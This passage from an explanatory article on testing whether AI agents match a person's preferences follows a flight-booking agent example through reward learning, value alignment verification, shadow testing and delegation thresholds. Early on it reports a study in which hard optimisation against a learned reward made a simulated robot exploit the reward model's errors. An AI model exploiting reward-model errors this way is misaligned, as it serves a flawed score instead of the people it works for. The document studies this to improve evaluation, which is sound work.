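Work from 2026 has found the same problem with newer methods and with human judgements. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better. These answers agreed with the true ranking in 97.6% of the pairs where the researcher expressed a preference, and the reward function trained on them reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs. The robot started from a policy that imitated ten demonstrations:

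| How the robot chose its movements | Drawer opened |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 of 10 runs |
| Gentle search for higher learned reward | 20 of 20 runs |
| Hard search for higher learned reward | 0 of 20 runs |

The trouble seems to have come from the 55 pairs whose movements the researcher couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. With only the other 245 pairs in their true order, it never did. The robot needed to distinguish nearly equal movements, but the high accuracy came from pairs with a clear winner. Ines's agent could have a similar problem if she skips the bookings where two flights seem about equally good.

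Held-out accuracy also did not identify which reward functions were safe to optimise. One was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true value of the movements the robot was considering. Another had a correlation of only 0.08 on the recorded data but 0.66 on the movements the robot was considering.

Bakshi and Bose found exceptions. Hard search helped in a window-opening task however many comparisons they used, and it became safe in the drawer task with 2,000 computer-generated comparisons. On another task, 2,000 weren't enough. The robots were simulated and the networks small, and a booking agent that ranks three flights has far fewer ways to exploit errors than a robot arm that can move in any direction. In a separate experiment, they had the robot pick the highest-scoring of several random variations on the imitated action. With a reward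 function trained on 500 comparisons, picking the best of 16 gave worse results than taking one at random. A real flight search can return hundreds of options, so a test with three flights per booking may miss errors that appear when the agent chooses from 300.

Reasons can help a program learn the right feature. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward functions for robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task's training data, the larger cube always had the same colour. In the picking task, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 98% with the original colours to 54% after the researchers swapped them. In the pushing task, it fell only from 100% to 98.7%.

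Hwang and colleagues then added the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison and trained the program to base its predictions on the stated reason. This raised accuracy in the picking task after the swap to 82%, or 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons. Ines could similarly note "quickest" or "cheapest" next to some of her past bookings. However, the reasons in the experiment were computer-generated and always correct. Ines may not remember why she booked a flight two years ago, and people in the choice blindness experiments sometimes gave reasons for choices they had never made.

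### How people drive and how they want to be driven

All the methods so far treat the demonstrated behaviour as the right standard. But a person may want an agent to behave differently from how she does, and then even an agent that imitates her perfectly doesn't match her preferences.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this question with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session they rode as passengers while the car drove parts of the course in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and disguised that style by changing the scenery, reordering the tasks and smoothing out jerky steering. Students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how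 closely it resembled their own driving.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four driving tasks. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than theirs, such as one with longer gaps to other cars and slower turns. But they didn't realise this. On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of their preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with how defensive they thought they were, but the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real one.

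So an agent could reproduce a student's driving perfectly, pass any test on held-out driving and still not drive the way the student wanted. Asking students whether the car should drive like them wouldn't have revealed the problem, because most would probably have said yes while imagining their own driving as more careful than it was.

The study was small, and students could choose from only four styles. The difference between their own and preferred styles was statistically significant on just two of the four tasks. The overall result (p = 0.012) is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis treated several ratings from the same student as independent.

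Later studies have mostly had similar results, with one clear exception. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic simulator that moved with the car. Its 32 participants gave a cautious style 8.40 out of 10 for comfort, a replay of their own driving 7.06 and a sporty style 5.80. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) had 14 participants adjust an automated car until they were comfortable with it. The result was slower and smoother than their own driving and kept a longer distance from other cars. Some of this difference may be due to the car's software, because participants could adjust only certain settings.

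The exception is *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation* by Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and Romano (2022), in which 24 people gave more positive feedback to a replay of their own driving than to any of three automated styles, though the difference was statistically significant only against the fastest. Haselberger and colleagues also list earlier studies that found a preference for one's own driving style and others that did not. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that people generally want a car to drive as they do, but it doesn't show how often people's preferences differ from their own driving, or by how much.

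Flight booking may have a smaller gap of this kind. Basu and colleagues connect their result to an earlier finding that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is in control. Ines is a passenger whether she or her agent books the flight, but she gives up control over the booking when the agent does it. When she books a 45-minute connection herself, she may have checked which gates the airline uses and decided that she can run. She might want an agent to leave her more time.

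### Demonstrations and simulated scenarios as evidence

A developer who has both Ines's real bookings and her simulated ones can use each to make up for some of the weaknesses of the other:

| | Real bookings | Simulated bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences for Ines | Real | None |
| Situations covered | Those that occurred | Any the simulator can present |
| Flights she turned down | Often missing from the record | Recorded |
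| Why features occur together | Airlines' prices and her circumstances | The simulator's design |
| Other influences on her choices | Employer's rules, habit, haste | Inattention, wanting the agent to pass |

Real bookings are useful mainly because Ines paid for them and took the flights, but their main weakness is that she didn't choose them to teach an agent. The reason for a trip can affect both the flights available and what she wants from them. If she makes urgent trips at short notice, when fares are high, an agent may wrongly infer that high fares make her care more about time. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with chatbots. Developers often collect preferences from whatever users happen to ask, so the type of request and the user's objective can be correlated in the data.

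Real bookings also leave out most rare situations. If Ines takes a long-haul trip with her children about once every two years, five years of history will contain two or three such trips on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none. A simulator can present 20 of them in an evening. But family trips are expensive, and Holt and Laury's lotteries suggest that hypothetical answers are least reliable when the stakes are high. Both sources are therefore weakest for rare, expensive trips, where a mistake costs the most.

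On ordinary trips, agreement between Ines's simulated answers and her real bookings is better evidence that the agent matches her preferences than a high score on either. If an agent calibrated only on her simulated answers also predicts her real bookings, its success can't come from a quirk of the simulator unless her real trips share that quirk. If it predicts them badly, the developer still has to find out why, because her simulated answers may have been careless or her employer may have restricted her real choices.

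Ines's real trips and simulated choices can agree and still leave the same question open. Her 40 real trips can't show whether she was minimising price or time. Her simulated choices rule out price alone, because she often turned down a cheaper connecting flight for the nonstop one, but she may have been paying for the morning departure rather than the shorter journey. If the quicker flight on the new route leaves in the evening, an agent that fits both sets of choices but has learned to pay for morning departures could save the €200 by booking her on the journey that takes nine hours longer.

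## Choosing tests that can expose a mismatch

A booking that forces a choice between a short journey and a morning departure, such as an evening nonstop flight or a cheaper morning connection, can show which of the two Ines pays for, which a hundred ordinary bookings can't.

Suppose she follows her real preference 94% of the time. When both explanations predict the same flight, her choice doesn't affect the odds between them. When they predict different flights, choosing the evening one multiplies the odds in favour of journey time by 0.94 ÷ 0.06, or about 16. A second such answer raises the combined factor to about 245.

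### Searching for disagreement

The tester can look for revealing bookings systematically:

1. Keep several models of Ines that all fit her answers so far.
2. Generate many bookings and run every model on each of them.
3. Pick a booking on which the models split as evenly as possible.
4. Ask Ines which flight she would take.
5. Give less weight to the models that predicted wrongly, and repeat until the remaining models agree on the kinds of trip she is likely to take.

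Machine-learning researchers call this query by committee. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes the committee as a set of models that learned from the same labelled data but differ from one another.

Suppose eight models value an hour of Ines's time at €10, €20 and so on up to €80. If a quicker flight costs €45 more for each hour it saves, four models predict she will take it and four predict she won't. Her answer counts against half of them, so three questions that each split the remaining models evenly can leave a single model if her answers are consistent. If one flight is both cheaper and quicker, all eight models predict she will choose it, so her answer doesn't help distinguish between them.

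Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used disagreement to compare nine programs that recognise handwritten digits. They generated images that one program confidently read as one digit and another program as a different digit. In terms of flights, their basic score for how well a booking x separates models A and B would be

score(x) = min(probability that A gives flight 1, probability that B gives flight 2)

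An image scores high only if both models are confident about it and they disagree. Thirty people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones. The model that best predicted their judgements overall did worse than several rivals on the ordinary images, so a test with only ordinary images would have favoured the wrong model.

But every program predicted each person's answers less accurately than the average of the other participants' answers did. A disagreement test can pick the best of several candidates even when they are all poor, and it can't find an error that they all share. If every model of Ines uses only price and journey time, no disagreement between them will reveal that she cares about departure time. The tester should therefore add models based on any feature that has always occurred together with another, and keep some randomly chosen bookings in the test.

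The same search can find gaps in written instructions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and gave them to 12 language models. Five of the models came from OpenAI, which publishes a specification of how its models should behave. AI judges flagged all five models' answers as violating or possibly violating the specification on 9.7% of the requests where the five disagreed most, and on 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The judges were unreliable, with any two agreeing only about 70% of the time. Even so, Ines's tester could give "no early flights" to several models and look for trips on which they disagree, which would probably include a trip to a funeral.

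### Value Alignment Verification

Brown and colleagues worked out the theory of a short test that a person could give to any agent, which they compare to a driving test. It starts from a definition of a close enough match. An agent with policy π′ is ε-value aligned with a person whose reward function is R if

V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε in every situation s

Here V\*(s) is the total reward, by the person's own standard, that the best possible policy would earn from situation s onwards. V^π′(s) is the total the agent's policy would earn. If ε is worth €20 to Ines, the agent must never leave her more than €20 worse off than the best policy would. An agent that costs her €5 on an average trip still fails if it costs her €500 in even one situation.

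A good test asks as few questions as possible while keeping two error rates within chosen limits:

- false-positive rate: the chance that a misaligned agent passes
- false-negative rate: the chance that an aligned agent fails

For Ines, a false positive is usually worse than a false negative, because it puts the wrong agent in charge of her money, while a false negative means some more calibration for her.

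For exact alignment, where ε is zero, Brown and colleagues define the aligned reward set:

ARS(R) = {R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}

OPT(R) is the set of policies that are optimal under R. An agent's reward function R′ belongs to the aligned set if everything the agent might consider optimal is also optimal for the person. This excludes agents that are indifferent between the person's policy and a worse one, which the consistent reward set lets in. When rewards are weighted sums of features, a sufficient condition for alignment is

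w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every situation s, every action a that is best for the person and every action b that is not. The agent's weights are w′, and Φ again gives the expected total of each feature. The consistent set has ≥ in place of >.

Each inequality is a possible test question, but most are redundant. Suppose Ines values an hour at €40 and cares only about price and time. The tester asks the agent whether it would pay €78 to save two hours, and then whether it would pay €82. If it says yes to €78 and no to €82, it values an hour at between €39 and €41. Those two answers determine its choice between any other two flights, except when saving an hour costs between €39 and €41.

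Brown and colleagues prove that efficient tests of exact alignment exist if the agent is rational, meaning that it always maximises some reward function, and if that function is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. How many questions the tester needs depends on what the agent can answer:

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 |
| Its reward for particular situations | At most k |
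| The total reward it expects from situations and actions | At most k(d + 1) |
| Which of two courses of events it prefers | Few; the number grows logarithmically |

Here k is the number of features and d is the largest number of situations that one action can lead to. In one example, a robot on a grid gains 50 points at its goal and loses 1 on each white square and 50 on each water square. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot on this grid. One checks that it would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and the other that it would rather cross white squares than water.

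If the tester can only observe actions and can't assume that the agent is rational, no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment, because an agent that chooses at random might get every answer right by luck. A held-out test on bookings has this limit.

Another theorem applies when the tester can construct the agent's environment. Two test environments are then enough to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same situations and reward function, even if actions have different effects. In both test environments, the agent can either stay in its current situation or take a gamble that leads to the person's favourite situation with probability α and otherwise to her least favourite.

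Suppose Ines rates a situation at 0.7 on a scale from 0 (her least favourite) to 1 (her favourite), and the permitted error is 0.05. The agent should stay in the environment where α is 0.65 and gamble in the one where α is 0.75. If it does, its rating of the situation must lie between 0.65 and 0.75. In general, the permitted error is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor for each later step.

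However, the tester needs the agent's choice for every situation in both environments, so the result doesn't give Ines a two-question test. With 1,000 situations, the tester needs about 2,000 choices and also has to know how Ines rates each situation.

### The driving experiment

Brown and colleagues also used a driving simulator to test a more practical version that doesn't require the person to state a reward function. An algorithm presented pairs of short drives and inferred the person's weights from which drive they preferred in each pair. It then removed redundant questions and those where the two drives differed in value by less than ε, and used the remaining questions as the test.

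With simulated people, the best tests classified agents with 100% accuracy. One of these tests used only six of the 100 questions that the simulated person had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers helped little.

In a pilot with real human preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned agents, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They supplied the preferences themselves and judged an agent aligned if its best drive looked reasonable. They acknowledge that an agent that passed this check could still be misaligned in situations that seldom arise during a reasonable drive. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would work for someone like Ines.

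### Testing a language-model agent

Rationality is the assumption that a language-model agent most clearly violates. We can infer the agent's choices on thousands of other bookings from its two answers about €78 and €82 only if it applies the same reward function to all of them. A language model might pay €78 to save two hours when the request mentions a meeting, but refuse to pay €60 for the same saving when it doesn't. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that a simple persona was enough to shift agents' risk taking systematically.

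That study also found that agents' judgements about responsibility had little to do with how they compromised with a partner. Pochampally's comparison of judgements and actions supports this finding. An agent's stated preference between two trips may therefore be a poor guide to which it would book. It is safer to have the agent make each test booking with its usual tools, several times and with the request worded differently, although observing these actions can't prove exact alignment.

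The assumption of linear features is less restrictive than it sounds, because a feature can be any function of the situation, such as "arrives after the children's bedtime". Ensuring that the agent and the tester use the same features is harder. A language model has no agreed list of features, and it may respond to something the tester never thought of. Brown and colleagues point to methods that let a robot detect when its features can't explain a person's input, and then ask what is missing.

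The third assumption is that the tester knows or can infer the principal's reward function. Ines can't state her weights, so the tester must infer them, and any error in the inferred weights also affects the test. If the tester wrongly infers that she values mornings, the test will reject a good agent and may pass a bad one.

Later methods for choosing questions don't use a fixed list of weights. *BED-LLM* (2025) represents a person's taste in films as a paragraph of text and picks the questions that should reveal the most about that taste. Its film recommendations were rated higher than those from simpler ways of choosing questions, but language models played the users. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from survey answers. It chooses each question by how much it should reveal about the answers the developer wants to predict, and stops when the best remaining question would add little.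 Both methods assume less about the principal, but they don't make the agent rational, so they can't restore the guarantee that an agent that gets a few answers right will get the rest right.

A test that looks for disagreements between a language-model agent and the person it serves is better at exposing a mismatch than at ruling one out. If the agent repeatedly books the morning connection when Ines wants the evening nonstop, it has a fault that needs fixing. If it books the nonstop every time, it has passed only on that choice, and the tester still has to check other kinds of trip.

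### Shadow testing

In a shadow test, the agent records what it would do in real situations while the principal makes the decision without seeing its choice. For example, each time Ines needs a flight, her agent searches for options and stores its pick. She searches at about the same time and books as usual. The tester saves both lists of options, because fares change and either Ines or the agent may have found a flight the other missed.

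Hospitals use the same method and call it a "silent trial". *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a program predicted how long each new heart patient would stay. The hospital kept the predictions for 1,052 admissions hidden from clinicians, and the researchers scored them month by month against the actual lengths of stay. Hiding the predictions matters because people may follow a program's advice. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that high agreement between a program and its users can be a sign that they rely on it too much.

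Shadow testing combines some strengths of simulated and real bookings. The consequences for Ines are real, the record includes the flights she turned down, and the mix of trips is the one the agent will face. The agent must also work with incomplete information, such as a calendar entry with no address. *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tested agents on public-service tasks, cautions that an agent that behaves well in a scenario with plenty of content may not behave well in the sparse situations that also occur in use.

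The method also has three weaknesses:

- It is slow. Ines takes about 50 flights a year, few of which will set one explanation of her choices against another.
- The agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. If it would have booked the wrong airport, the record shows one error, but not what it would have done after landing there.
- Her real choice is an imperfect standard, since she may have been in a hurry or following her employer's rules. *The silent trial* acknowledges a similar problem in a test of a program for detecting blocked kidneys. It counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, but that can also depend on the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgement.

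Shadow testing makes most sense after simulated tests and before the agent can spend money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this order for safety-critical systems, followed by a limited release with safeguards. For Ines, a limited release could mean the agent books only refundable tickets.

### Rare and costly cases

A test that samples trips as they occur will contain few of the ones where a mistake is expensive. To estimate the total cost of an agent's mistakes as precisely as possible, the tester should choose the number of test bookings of each type in proportion to

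share of real trips × cost of a mistake × √(p(1 − p))

where p is a rough guess at the agreement rate for that type. In the earlier example, 70% of Ines's trips were familiar, with 84% agreement and €20 per mistake. The other 30% were unfamiliar, with 55% agreement and €150 per mistake. Out of 100 test bookings, the formula assigns about 19 to familiar trips and 81 to unfamiliar ones.

The raw agreement rate on such a test is misleading, so the tester has to weight each type by how often it really occurs. Suppose the agent matches Ines on 16 of the 19 familiar bookings and 45 of the 81 unfamiliar ones. The raw rate is 61%, but the estimate for her real trips is

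0.7 × 16/19 + 0.3 × 45/81 ≈ 76%

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) used the same approach to compare a small language model with the larger one it had learned from. Both models had decided whether to contact a care worker about a job in each of 880 cases. A professional scheduler judged 192 of these cases without knowing which model had made which decision. The sample included all 77 cases where the models disagreed, 49 of the 235 where both rejected the worker and 66 of the 568 where both approved the worker. The researchers then weighted the results to represent all 880 cases. Where the models disagreed, the scheduler sided with the small model 48 times and the large one 29 times.

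The cases where the models agreed were also worth checking, because both models could be wrong. After weighting, the small model approved 27% of the workers the scheduler would have rejected, and the large model approved 20%. The small model's higher rate had not shown up when the researchers used the large model's decisions as the standard.

Choosing scenarios only by their stakes wastes tests. Brown and colleagues tried a rule that selects situations where the best action is much better than the average one, but it produced many redundant questions because situations are often important for the same reason. For example, ten expensive family trips may all test whether the agent avoids short connections. It is better to look for expensive trips on which the models of Ines predict different choices.

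### When to retest

A test result applies only to the version of the agent tested and to the person's preferences when she answered. The agent changes whenever its developer replaces the language model, edits the prompt or connects a new tool, and it may change as it adds to its memory.

After an update, the tester can run the old and new versions on the same 400 simulated bookings. If they pick different flights in only 12, the agreement rate on those 400 bookings can't have changed by more than 3 percentage points, whatever Ines would have chosen. If they differ in 80, Ines needs to judge some of those, starting with the most expensive. The bookings should include unusual trips, because an update may change the agent's behaviour only on those trips.

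The principal can change too. Ines might have another child, get a better-paid job or develop a bad back. The tester can check for gradual changes by asking her to redo 25 of her old bookings every few months. At her usual consistency of 88%, she would answer about three differently. If she hadn't changed, she would answer seven or more differently only about 2% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to recalibrate.

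Regular shadow tests can detect both kinds of change, though they can't distinguish them without the repeated bookings. They also become harder to run once the agent is booking flights by itself. Ines could solve this by still booking a random tenth of her trips herself, before she sees the agent's choice.

### How close a match has to be

How good an agent needs to be depends on what its principal wants to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* analyses the extreme case in which a person would rather let the agent decide than decide for herself, whatever the decision. Formally, for every set of options A and every option a in it,

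expected u(agent's choice from A) ≥ expected u(a)

where u is the person's utility function and the expectations use her own beliefs.

Under some technical conditions, the paper proves that this holds only if the agent's preferences match hers almost perfectly. She may disagree with the agent beforehand, since it may know more than she does. But if she learned exactly what it believes and values, whenever she preferred one option to another, the agent would have to prefer it too. If they still disagreed about any pair of options, she might face a choice between just those two, and then she would be worse off for having delegated.

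Much less agreement is enough when the range of decisions is narrow. In one of the paper's examples, a person will have to accept or decline a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, and she is sure that it rains whenever the agent says 60% and never when it says 40%. At a price of 90 cents, an agent that says 60% declines a bet that she would accept if she knew its forecast. Despite this disagreement, delegating leaves her no worse off, because she would also have declined on her own. At prices between 40 and 60 cents the agent does better than she would, and at other prices it makes the same choice she would.

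Better information doesn't always make up for different values. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one of the values that the box does not contain, but he values opening it at either 4 more or 3 less than she does. If he shared her values, his information would raise her average to about 2.33. Because he doesn't, his choices give her an average of about 1.92, which is less than 2, so she should decide for herself.

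The paper assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, and it acknowledges that neural networks may not. Its warning about delegating everything probably applies even more to a language model, whose preferences can change with the wording of a request. For delegating one kind of task, the comparison needs only measured results:

minimum agreement rate = 1 − (value of delegating ÷ cost of a mismatch)

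Suppose that delegating a booking saves Ines 20 minutes, worth about €13 to her. If a mismatch costs €20, as on her familiar trips, delegation is worthwhile if the agent agrees with her at least 33% of the time. If a mismatch costs €150, as on unfamiliar trips, the agent has to agree with her at least 91% of the time. With agreement rates of 84% and 55%, she should let it book familiar trips and book the others herself. A hundred test bookings are plenty to decide about familiar trips, because even the bottom of the confidence interval, 76%, is far above 33%.

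This calculation uses average costs, so she still needs a purchase limit to guard against rare, large losses. It also depends on her using the measured agreement rate instead of her impression of the agent. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) uses a formal model to show how people who misjudge an AI's alignment with them can make poor decisions about when to delegate.

Ines may also delegate more than she intends. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options can gain real authority over a decision even if a person formally approves it. For trips she wants to decide herself, she should be able to see the flights her agent left out, or at least the cheapest and the quickest.
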